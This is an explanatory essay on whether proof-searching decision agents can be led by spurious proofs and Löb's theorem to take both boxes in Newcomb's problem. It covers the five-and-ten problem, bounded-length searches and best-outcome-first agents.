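# Can a decision agent that acts on proofs be led to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem?

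## Newcomb's problem for an agent that acts on proofs

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it knows and values. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) published the first analysis of it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

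| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, and nothing the agent does now can change what the opaque box contains, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, it does so even if the prediction is certain to be right. A two-boxer of this kind takes both boxes deliberately, expecting $1,000, and regards the problem as an unusual one that rewards irrationality.

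A proof-based agent can take both boxes for a reason quite different from the causal theorist's argument, which appears nowhere in its code. The agent searches a formal theory for proofs of what each action would yield, then takes the action with the larger proved payoff. By that standard it should take one box, for a million rather than a thousand. Some versions take both boxes anyway, which is a mistake by their own measure. The puzzle is how a search that accepts only valid proofs could lead them to make it.

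### The problem as a program

The proof-based treatment replaces the story with two deterministic programs. A() is the agent, and returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. U() is the world program: it contains the agent and returns the payoff in dollars. A() has access to the source code of both. Vladimir Slepnev's post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) writes Newcomb's problem in a few lines of code, equivalent to these:

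```
U():
    opaque = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    extra  = 1,000 if A() = 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first line of the body represents the predictor. It runs the agent and fills the opaque box according to the result. The second line is the agent's choice. Both lines call the same function with no input, so both calls return the same number, and two of the four outcomes in the table cannot occur. A payoff of $1,001,000, for example, would require A() to return 1 in the first line and 2 in the second.

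What remains follows by substitution. Suppose A()=1. Then the first line gives 1,000,000, the second gives 0, and U() returns 1,000,000. Suppose instead that A()=2. Then the first line gives 0, the second gives 1,000, and U() returns 1,000. With an arrow for "if ... then", the two results are:

- A()=1 → U()=1,000,000
- A()=2 → U()=1,000

These are the genuine implications. They are derived from the text of U() and the fact that A() has a single value, without using the code of A(), so they hold for any agent. A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that U() doesn't have to refer to the agent by name. It could contain two differently written programs in place of the two calls to A(), and the agent could decide in the same way as long as it can prove that both return what A() returns.

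Slepnev's agent searches proofs up to some maximum length, collects every sentence of the form A()=a → U()=u that it finds proved, and returns the action that goes with the largest u. Other versions differ in their search order, when they stop, and which default action they take when they find nothing. All of them need a program that can refer to its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees that such programs exist.

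A() returns one value, so at least one of the two genuine implications has a false "if" clause. This is odd, because an agent that takes one box has relied on a sentence about what happens if it takes two, although it is a mathematical fact that it does not. Slepnev replies that only the winning sentence needs a true "if" clause, and the agent makes that clause true by acting on the sentence. He wanted to give "could" a meaning in a world without uncertainty, where a program that knows its own code completely still compares alternatives.

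In August 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the forum Less Wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the theory as combining two ideas. The first is that an agent should choose a whole policy, a map from observations to actions, before it takes any observation into account. The second is that it should treat its choice as fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor. Vladimir Nesov built on this to develop a notion he called "ambient control". In 2010 Slepnev, who credits both men and Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, turned it into a search for proofs. By the end of 2011 the discussion had moved on to agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops and therefore whether a given sentence has a proof. Soares and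 Fallenstein's own version also needs such an oracle. They offer it as a definition of choosing the best policy and do not suggest that anyone could run it.

### What a formal theory can and cannot prove

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and the agent uses it unless another theory is named. PA writes zero as 0 and the number after x as x′, so 0′ is one and 0′′ is two. Two of its axioms are x+0 = x and x+y′ = (x+y)′. A proof that one plus one is two takes three steps: 0′+0′ = (0′+0)′ by the second axiom, 0′+0 = 0′ by the first, and so 0′+0′ = 0′′. PA also has infinitely many axioms of induction, one for each formula.

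Arithmetic is enough for an agent because numbers can encode programs, sentences and proofs. These are all strings of symbols, and once each string has a number, a sentence such as "A()=2" becomes a sentence about numbers. If a program halts and returns 1, PA proves that it does, because the proof can follow the computation step by step.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes. An agent with such a theory could find a proof that two-boxing pays a billion dollars, and another that it pays nothing. A sound theory proves only true sentences, so it is also consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true. A consistent theory may still be unsound, because it may contain a false axiom that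 it cannot refute. The next section of the argument gives an example of such an axiom.

A theory is incomplete if it leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. For example, a consistent theory becomes incomplete when it loses an axiom that the others don't imply. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that adding axioms can't always make a theory complete. Any consistent formal theory with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical sentence undecided, and so does every consistent extension of it whose axioms a machine can recognise. The arithmetic condition matters because the theory of addition alone, without multiplication, is complete. For a proof-based agent, the theorem means that a sentence about its payoff might be true and have no proof.

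### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Since proofs have code numbers, a theory T can express claims about its own proofs. We write □P for the sentence "P is provable in T". Even when P is about the contents of a box, □P is the claim that some number codes a proof of P. If ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0=1, then ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of T.

The argument relies mainly on three facts about □, and the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why they hold for PA. First, if T proves P, then T proves □P, because checking a given proof is a finite calculation. Second, T proves that a proof of P→Q and a proof of P can be combined into a proof of Q. Third, T proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact proved inside T.

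By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory T with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The proof uses a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G, so G amounts to "G has no proof". If T proved G, it would prove □G by the first fact and ¬□G by the equivalence, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. PA can carry out this elementary reasoning, so T proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If T also proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, which a consistent T cannot do.

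An exercise in the same textbook yields an example of a consistent but unsound theory, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, and there is no such proof. It is unsound because the new axiom is false, given that PA is consistent.

Löb's theorem is that, for any sentence P, if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. Martin Löb proved it in the 1950s, answering a question about sentences that amount to "I am provable". It follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few steps.

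1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Then T also proves the contrapositive, ¬P → ¬□P.
2. Let T* be the theory T with ¬P as an extra axiom. T* proves ¬□P, which is the claim that T has no proof of P.
3. T has no proof of P exactly when T* is consistent. If T* proved a contradiction, T could prove P by reductio ad absurdum, and if T proved P, then T* would prove both P and ¬P. T itself can verify this equivalence.
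4. So T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T* is inconsistent.
5. By the equivalence in step 3, T proves P.

Conversely, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Provability Logic* points out. By Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of P, a theory that proved □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, would prove ⊥.

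Löb's theorem implies that T can prove □P → P only if it already proves P. This is surprising because, if T is sound, everything it proves is true, so □P → P is true for every P. For example, PA cannot prove the sentence "if 0=1 is provable in PA, then 0=1", even though that sentence is true.

So the theorem needs a proof of □P → P, not just its truth. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008) contains a puzzle based on confusing the two. If the theorem is written as the implication (□C → C) → C, propositional logic yields ¬□C → C, so every unprovable sentence is true, including 2=1. The error is in writing the theorem that way. Löb's theorem converts a proof of □C → C into a proof of C, and this relies on the fact that whenever T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is provable. Merely assuming a sentence does not let T derive that it is provable. T does prove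 the version with a □ on both sides, □(□C → C) → □C.

An agent that acts on proofs can make sentences of the form □P → P true by its design, and in a way that the theory can verify. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) give a small example in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. They study programs that read one another's source code and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. They regard this game as analogous to Newcomb's problem. Their program FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although joint defection also looks stable. To see why, let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that it cooperates if PA proves P, and PA can establish this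 from the code, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. The proof assumes only that a proof of cooperation would bring about cooperation. Cooperation is a good outcome for FairBot, but Löb's theorem applies equally to a sentence P whose truth would leave its agent worse off.

### False "if" clauses and spurious proofs

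The arrow in A()=a → U()=u is the "if ... then" of classical logic, which is weaker than the everyday phrase. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false. A theory that proves ¬P therefore proves P → Q for any Q, because ¬P implies "¬P or Q", which is equivalent to P → Q. For example, PA proves that if 0=1 then the opaque box is empty.

Soares and Fallenstein show how this affects a search for the best action. They take an environment with three policies, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and run the search on a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, and therefore proves that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3. It proves the same about High, for which 3 is the correct value. A search that starts with outcome 3 accepts whichever of these two policies it tries first, so it may report Med as the best policy even though it relies only on theorems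 of PA.

A spurious proof is a valid proof of "if I do a, the payoff is u" that works only because the theory also proves that the agent does not do a. The same reasoning would prove the statement with any other payoff in place of u, so the proof gives no information about what doing a would lead to.

In Newcomb's problem, a spurious implication is easy to recognise because it gives an action a different utility from the genuine one. The theory always proves the genuine implication A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. Suppose it also proves A()=1 → U()=5. Since U() cannot equal both numbers, the theory then proves A()≠1, and therefore A()=1 → U()=u for every u. So if the theory proves two different utilities for an action, it also proves that the agent does not take that action.

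Suppose that a search finds A()=1 → U()=5 and A()=2 → U()=1,000, and that the agent acts before the search reaches the genuine implication for one-boxing. The agent takes both boxes because 1,000 is more than 5. It receives $1,000, so the second sentence is true. The first sentence is also true, because its "if" clause is false. The agent has missed out on a million dollars, even though every sentence it believed was true. The two-boxing agents share this pattern, and the failure is hard to see from inside the theory because the agent makes the first sentence true by acting on it.

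A commenter on Slepnev's post made the same point using probabilities instead of proofs. In the example, a world pays 1,000 if A()=1 and 5 otherwise, and a function assigns probabilities to sentences. The function gives 99% to "if A()=1 the payoff is 1" and 99% to "if A()=2 the payoff is 5". An agent that trusts the function returns 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are then true, so scoring the function on how often it gives high probability to false sentences would not reveal a problem. Slepnev replied that the distinction between truth and provability seemed to be "the heart of decision theory". The example gives some support to this view, because requiring the agent's beliefs to be true does not exclude the behaviour. Whatever does exclude it must come from limits on what the theory can prove or from the way the agent uses the proofs.

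Spurious proofs always exist for an agent that halts. If A() returns 1, PA can prove A()≠2 by tracing the run to its end, and from that it can prove that two-boxing pays any sum at all. But that proof has to retrace the entire search, so an agent that limits proof length acts before its search could reach it. The danger is a shorter proof of the same conclusion, which the search could reach.

One such route starts with an argument that an onlooker can make. The agent will find the two genuine implications, and a million beats a thousand, so A()=1 and A()≠2. A reader of Slepnev's post asked why the agent could not make the same argument itself, conclude A()≠2, and then prove whatever it liked about two-boxing. The answer that emerged was that the argument assumes no further proof will show a higher payoff for two-boxing, and this assumption is justified only if the theory is consistent. By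 Gödel's second theorem, the theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot complete the argument and is protected from this route.

Löb's theorem might provide another route to taking both boxes. It requires only a proof of one sentence of the form □P → P, whereas the onlooker's argument assumed that the whole theory is consistent. An agent's own rule for acting on proofs can make such a sentence provable, as FairBot's does. Whether a proof-based agent in Newcomb's problem does this for a harmful P depends on exactly what it searches for and what it does when it finds it.

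Let U() be the program above, and let T be a formal theory strong enough for Gödel's and Löb's theorems to apply. Let A() be a program that searches for proofs in T of sentences about its actions and payoffs. Its search procedure fixes which sentences it looks for and in what order, when it stops, how it chooses an action from what it has found, and what it does by default if it finds nothing. The question is then which combinations of search procedure and theory T result in A()=2.

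## The case that exhaustive search leads to two-boxing even with true axioms

Löb's theorem can lead an agent to two-box even if its axioms are all true and its search never misses a proof. The clearest case is the two-box-seeking agent, which takes both boxes if it finds a proof that two-boxing pays more, and otherwise takes one. This design looks safe because the agent one-boxes by default. The genuine implications from actions to payoffs also favour one-boxing, so one would expect the search to find no proof that two-boxing pays more.

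More exactly, the agent searches T for a proof of any sentence of the form

(A()=2 → U()=x) ∧ (A()=1 → U()=y), with x greater than y,

where ∧ means "and", and x and y come from a fixed list of amounts that includes 0 and 1,000. If it finds such a proof it returns 2, and otherwise it returns 1. The search is exhaustive. Let P be the sentence of this form with x = 1,000 and y = 0, so that P amounts to "two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields $0".

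1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the search finds a proof of P, or first finds a proof of another sentence of the same form.
2. Every sentence of that form puts two-boxing ahead, so the agent returns 2 in either case.
3. By the text of U(), the payoff is then $1,000, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not return 1, so the second half of P has a false "if" clause and is vacuously true. So P is true.
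5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of A() and U() and elementary facts about proofs. T can follow them, so T proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
7. The search therefore succeeds, and the agent takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

All the axioms in this argument are true. T could be PA, and P is a true sentence with a valid proof. T also proves the genuine implication for one-boxing, but together with P this implies only that A()≠1, which is true. The search does not stop at the genuine pair of implications because they favour one-boxing, and the agent stops only for proofs that favour two-boxing.

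Unlike the onlooker's argument for A()≠2, this one doesn't require T to prove its own consistency, because the agent takes the same action whatever the search finds.

### The five-and-ten problem

The original argument concerns a simpler choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The universe program, U(), returns 10 if A()=10 and 5 if A()=5. The agent program, A(), spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form (A()=5 → U()=x) ∧ (A()=10 → U()=y), where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. The agent therefore errs if it proves that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. They conclude that the agent always takes the five if it searches for long enough, and that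 more thought would not correct the error.

The five-and-ten problem becomes Newcomb's problem when two-boxing replaces taking the five and one-boxing replaces taking the ten. The substitution works because U() calls A() twice and gets the same answer, so the payoff depends on a single value, as in the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant treat Newcomb-like problems as a further difficulty, which arises when the world contains several approximate copies of the agent. The copy inside U() is exact, so that difficulty doesn't arise here, and the predictor doesn't cause the agent's mistake.

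Ian Televan, commenting on the forum post *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), questioned whether the program makes a mistake at all, since its code contains no instruction to maximise anything. It is written to return 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and it does. Demski replied that the program is a bad design because it takes the five when the ten is better, and that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs could easily write it. He added that someone had once seriously proposed something like it.

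An earlier note, Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), motivates this design. It observes that realistic agents can rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best, so a more modest aim is to improve on a known option. Fallenstein calls an agent with this aim a "meliorizer". It takes a fallback action unless it finds, within a time limit, a proof that some particular other action yields more. If the fallback is one-boxing and the alternative is two-boxing, the meliorizer is the two-box-seeking agent with a time limit. Fallenstein finds it vulnerable even with a sound proof system.

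The same note contrasts it with a "satisficer", which takes an action once it proves that the action meets a fixed target. A satisficer never has to value an action it does not take. If its target is $1,000,000 and its theory is sound, it cannot two-box, because acting on a proof that two-boxing meets the target would make the proved sentence false. An agent that searches from the best outcome down has similar protection. A satisficer with a target of $500 could still two-box, but its proof that two-boxing meets the target would be genuine.

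### Whether the argument is circular

The agent two-boxes because P has a proof, and P is true because the agent two-boxes. Demski and Garrabrant concede that this "sounds circular" but maintain that it is logically correct. They are right, as we can see by writing out the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees. The proof uses a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → P. Such sentences exist for the same reason that Gödel's G does.

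1. Assume □ψ. Since T proves that ψ implies □ψ → P, it follows that □(□ψ → P).
2. From □ψ it also follows that □□ψ. Combining this with line 1 gives □P.
3. T proves □P → P from the code of the agent and the world. So P follows.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that □ψ → P, with no assumption left over. This is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ. With line 4, it proves P.

No line depends on a later one, and line 4 discharges the temporary assumption □ψ. The argument never assumes P or that P has a proof. It takes the conditional □P → P from the agent's design, and this conditional would be harmless if P had no proof. The circularity is in the agent's relation to its own proofs, and T can describe that relation without circular reasoning. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses the name for low valuations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling,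 which fits P well.

A commenter on the post *pitfalls with proofs* objected that Löb's theorem has no useful meaning for an agent unless the agent can prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. The commenter added that a system able to prove □P → P in general would be inconsistent. That is true, but the argument needs □P → P for only one sentence, and T can prove that instance from the agent's code without the general principle. The post's author also replied that the argument never asks the agent to prove its consistency. An outsider does need to assume that T is consistent, but only to take its theorems seriously.

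### What the argument assumes

The derivation assumes that the search is long enough to reach a proof of P, that T can prove the search is long enough, and that finding a proof determines what the agent does. All three assumptions hold by construction for an exhaustive two-box-seeking agent, because it returns 2 exactly when a suitable sentence is provable, but each can fail for other agents.

Suppose the agent's limit on proof length is too low for it to find any proof. It then one-boxes by default and receives $1,000,000. P is false for this agent, and T can disprove it by tracing the agent's short run. P is a theorem for the agent that searches exhaustively, and that agent receives $999,000 less.

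T may also lack the axioms needed to prove that the search would succeed. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that the Löbian step fails if the theory doesn't have the agent's source code as an axiom. In Newcomb's problem, T could still derive both genuine implications from the text of U(), but nothing in T would exclude A()=1, so T could not prove P. The two-box-seeking agent would find no proof and take one box.

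The commenter adds that this restores a clean barrier between the decision process and the rest of the world, which proof-based agents were supposed to do without. The barrier is a drawback in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a differently written program that computes the same answer. T cannot prove that the two programs agree without the agent's code, and without that proof it cannot prove the genuine implications either.

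The remaining premise, that finding a proof settles the action, has attracted the most pointed criticism. The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* disputes the step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the five". If the agent stops at any proof that ranks the two actions, it might first find one that favours the ten. To rule this out, the theory would have to prove that no contrary proof comes earlier, and the post's author sees no way for it to do so. If the agent instead looks for a proof of one particular sentence and ignores all others, the step is sound, but the author finds the result uninteresting because the agent was built to take five dollars at most.

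The criticism is right that the derivation above, as it stands, fails for an agent that stops at any ranking. But the two alternatives are not the only ones. Demski and Garrabrant's agent looks for a family of sentences that all favour the five, and it has a default that lets it take the ten. Its search rule is therefore lopsided without naming a single target sentence. A meliorizer's search is lopsided in the same way, for a sensible reason.

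The outcome depends on how the agent is written. A mirror-image agent, which one-boxes if it finds a proof that one-boxing pays more and otherwise two-boxes, takes one box. It doesn't need Löb's theorem to do so, because the genuine implications already rank one-boxing first. The Löbian argument also works for this agent, with P replaced by "one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $0". If that sentence is provable, the agent one-boxes, which makes the sentence true. When a reader of the *Decision Theory* post asked what favours the five over the ten, Demski answered that the asymmetry has to come from the agent's source code.

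Another reader, Eigil Rischel, asked why both arguments don't apply to the same agent, which would prove that it takes each action and make the theory inconsistent. For the two-box-seeking agent, the argument for one-boxing would have to start from "if it is provable that one-boxing pays more, the agent one-boxes". But this agent one-boxes only if it finds no proof in favour of two-boxing. Even given a proof that one-boxing pays more, T could rule out a proof for two-boxing only by assuming its own consistency. After another commenter replied, Rischel also concluded that a proof is enough for the agent to take the five, whereas taking the ten requires that a proof be absent.

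Step 4 also relies on the agent never one-boxing, because the second half of P is vacuous only in that case. A commenter called Gurkenglas suggested exploiting this by having the agent always give the action it doesn't favour a tiny probability ε. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that believed the spurious payoffs would expect 5 − 5ε but get 5 + 5ε, so acting on the belief would no longer confirm it.

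Garrabrant replied that this makes the agent explore, which is different from being uncertain. Uncertainty alone often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still apply the usual reasoning to that 95% case. He also proposed a case with a twin that runs the same code, where both get nothing if their choices differ. A Löbian proof that the twin takes the five could then mislead the agent. Gurkenglas answered that if the twins had separate random bits, neither could prove that the other would do the same, and the exchange ended there. The predictor in Newcomb's problem also runs the agent's code, so a remedy that covers only the agent's own choice may be incomplete.

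### Searches with a length limit

Löb's theorem in its usual form puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. The claim that the agent takes the five if it searches "long enough" therefore needs a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. Critch (2016) proves one in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. He measures length in characters because even a three-line proof could be too long for any computer to store.

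Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. Then, by Critch's theorem, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold k̂.

To grow fast enough, the function f must outgrow the encoded length of a proof whose size is of order log k. Writing down the number k takes about log k characters, and encoding a proof as an object that T can reason about takes extra space. Critch expects encoding to multiply length by no more than a constant in practical theorem provers, in which case f only has to outgrow log k.

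He follows the five lines with ψ above, keeping track of proof length at each one. The argument for ψ is the same for every large k, so one general proof in T, of fixed length, covers them all. Substituting a particular k into that proof adds about log k characters. For large k the result fits within the bound in ψ, and p(k) follows.

Critch applies his own result to FairBot with a limit of k characters. For large k, two copies cooperate with each other. When he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected each search to wait for the other until both ran out and the copies defected.

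The theorem also covers the two-box-seeking agent. Let Aₖ be that agent with a limit of k characters, and let p(k) be P with Aₖ as the agent. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds that proof or another in favour of two-boxing, so Aₖ two-boxes and p(k) is true. T can prove this implication for all k together. With f(k) = k, the theorem then gives a threshold above which T proves p(k). Since p(k) gives one-boxing a payoff of $0 and the genuine implication gives it $1,000,000, Aₖ cannot one-box for any k above the threshold, so it takes both boxes.

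The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its size, so it doesn't determine what an agent with a given limit does. It does show that limiting proof length doesn't protect agents in general. The Löbian proof is based on the agent's code rather than a trace of its run, and its length grows so slowly with k that a large enough search will include it.

### A supplier of valid but misleading proofs

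Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by giving their agent a default of 10 and a search for reasons to take the 5. They then consider an agent with no default, which looks for any proof of what the two actions yield and takes the better one. Its choice depends on the order of the search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the genuine proof is very easy. But they warn that a spurious proof can also be short, and that its length hardly grows when the universe becomes harder to predict. If the universe is replaced with a more complicated program that provably behaves the same way, they expect the shortest proof to be a spurious one that bypasses the complication. They give no derivation of this, and the Löbian argument doesn't carry over directly, because a contrary proof could now come first.

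Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs threaten updateless decision theory, and other forum members asked for a formal version. Slepnev (2012) supplied this earlier worked example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His world pays 5 for one action, the bad one, and 10 for anything else, and nothing in the agent's code favours the bad action. The proof search is separate from the agent, which receives a proof as input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields u and that not taking this action yields at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it tackles the problem by its own means.

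The bias is in Q, Slepnev's name for the program that supplies the proof. He needs a program because a proof cannot be long enough to quote itself in full, whereas a short program can produce a long proof that refers to the program. Let X be the sentence "the bad action yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5", where the agent runs on whatever Q returns. Q goes through all proofs in order and returns the first proof of X, ignoring proofs of anything else.

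Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which checks it, accepts it and takes the bad action. The agent gets 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half has a false "if" clause, so it is also true. The theory can prove each of these steps from the code, so it proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore takes the bad action and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

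This too translates into Newcomb's problem. Let both calls in U() run the agent on the output of Q, and let X be "two-boxing yields $1,000, and not two-boxing yields at most $1,000". The agent then accepts a valid proof and takes both boxes. Checking the proof more carefully wouldn't help, because it contains no error. Slepnev tentatively concludes that an agent can't rely on just any searcher that returns only valid arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

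*pitfalls with proofs* similarly says that if a robot obeys every proof that it will take a certain action, someone could use such proofs to make it do anything. The action is "arbitrary" in the sense that whoever writes the supplier can aim Q at a different sentence, which creates a different program with different theorems true of it. Any fixed combination of agent and supplier still takes only one action, and a consistent theory cannot prove that it takes two.

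Q is malicious by design, but Slepnev warns that a bad searcher could arise by accident. Suppose that the world does a long calculation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that the good action is best then has to deal with the calculation, while the spurious proof for the bad action can ignore that branch and stay about as short as before. A searcher that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might therefore reach the spurious one first. Slepnev says only that this may happen and doesn't prove it for any specific searcher. He adds that if the calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof could lead the agent to the correct action.

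## The case that true axioms and a search from the best outcome down are enough

The two-box-seeking agent responds to a proof that one-boxing pays badly by taking both boxes, which makes the proved sentence true. Slepnev's 2010 agent, by contrast, takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove within a length limit. If it proved that it would not take some action, it could go on to prove that this action pays a billion dollars, and it would then take it. That would make what it first proved false, which cannot happen if the axioms are true.

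A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* spelled out the argument in steps. The steps below apply it to Newcomb's problem and make the length limit explicit.

1. Let a be the action that the agent returns and u the payoff that goes with it, the largest it found. Returning a makes the "if" clause of A()=a → U()=u true. If the theory is sound, U() therefore really returns u, so u is at most 1,000,000.
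2. Suppose that the agent also found a spurious payoff for the other action, b, alongside the genuine one. U() cannot equal both, so the two proofs together refute A()=b.
3. A few more lines then prove A()=b → U()=1,000,000,000.
4. If this longer proof is within the limit, the agent found it, and u was not the largest payoff it found. That contradicts step 1.
5. So the agent found only the genuine payoffs. A million is more than a thousand, and it takes one box.

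Slepnev's own version is looser. If an agent derived a contradiction from a rejected action, it would expect unlimited utility from that action and take it, which would "prove the Peano axioms inconsistent or something". The word "inconsistent" is justified for this agent because its search always ends, so PA can trace the run and prove the true payoff as well as the false one.

Another commenter worried that the search might never end, because U() calls the agent and the agent examines U(). Slepnev answered that the agent looks for proofs about U() and never runs it, so the recursion doesn't start. He suggested that the agent could return a random action or zero if it finds no proofs.

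### Where the length limit matters

The argument relies on the limit on proof length twice. Step 2 assumes that the agent has found the genuine payoffs, and step 4 assumes that the limit allows a proof somewhat longer than the spurious and genuine proofs combined. Step 4 could fail for a spurious proof close to the limit, because the agent would reach the limit before it could derive a payoff of a billion dollars from the conflict.

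Such a proof is harmless. Suppose only that the theory is sound and that the genuine proof for one-boxing is within the limit. The largest payoff the agent finds is then at least 1,000,000, and by step 1 that payoff is real. Two-boxing really pays 1,000, so the agent must have taken one box. The payoffs in any spurious proofs it found about two-boxing were too small to affect the choice.

The limit therefore only needs to be large enough to include the genuine proof for one-boxing. A discussion under the 2012 post *A model of UDT without proof limits* reached much the same conclusion about a world where action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. One participant argued that spurious proofs could never influence a choice, since the winning sentence always has a true "if" clause and the others give lower payoffs. Someone replied with the familiar counterexample, in which a genuine proof that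 action 1 yields 5 beats a spurious proof that action 2 yields 0. The participant then noticed that this happens only if the agent misses the proof that action 2 yields 10, which a large enough limit would include. In another reply, a commenter agreed that the genuine proofs "kill" the spurious ones and added that this had been the idea of the 2010 post.

Slepnev's agent takes one box at every limit above some threshold, but may take both below it. By contrast, Critch's theorem implies that the two-box-seeking agent takes both boxes at every limit above some threshold.

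The weakness is that someone has to set the limit on proof length before the agent meets its world, and the length of the genuine proof depends on that world. If the predictor performs a long calculation only when it is about to put the million in the opaque box, only the proof for one-boxing gets longer. An agent whose limit falls between the two lengths finds only the proof for two-boxing, which is genuine, and takes both boxes. Raising the limit helps, but the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. One commenter doubted that the search could finish even on Slepnev's few lines of Newcomb code, and Slepnev agreed that the scheme was impractical.

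### Asking about the best outcome first

An oracle that answers whether a sentence has a proof removes the limit. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* rewrites the collecting agent to ask the oracle about every pair of an action and a payoff, keep the provable pairs, and take the action from the pair with the highest payoff. The agent could ask fewer questions by starting at the highest payoff and stopping at the first "yes", since the first provable payoff on the way down is also the highest. The two methods can differ only in how they break ties.

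In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, described the second method as a definition of the best available action. Their procedure takes a finite list of outcomes, a finite set of actions, and descriptions of the world and the agent:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A()=a → U()=o", return a
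return the first action
```

This is the best-outcome-first agent. The last line is its default action, which it takes only if no outcome on the list is provable for any action.

For Newcomb's problem, the list is the four payoffs in the original table: 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. If one-boxing comes first in the order of actions, the agent makes three queries.

| Query | Answer | Reason |
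|---|---|---|
| A()=1 → U()=1,001,000 | No | After a "yes", the agent would take one box and receive $1,000,000, so PA would have proved a false sentence. |
| A()=2 → U()=1,001,000 | No | After a "yes", the agent would take both boxes and receive $1,000, so PA would again have proved a false sentence. |
| A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 | Yes | This is the genuine implication for one-boxing. |

The agent returns 1 without making the remaining five queries. Reversing the order of the actions adds one query, A()=2 → U()=1,000,000. The answer is again "no", because a "yes" would lead the agent to take both boxes and receive $1,000. The next query is the genuine implication for one-boxing, so the agent still returns 1.

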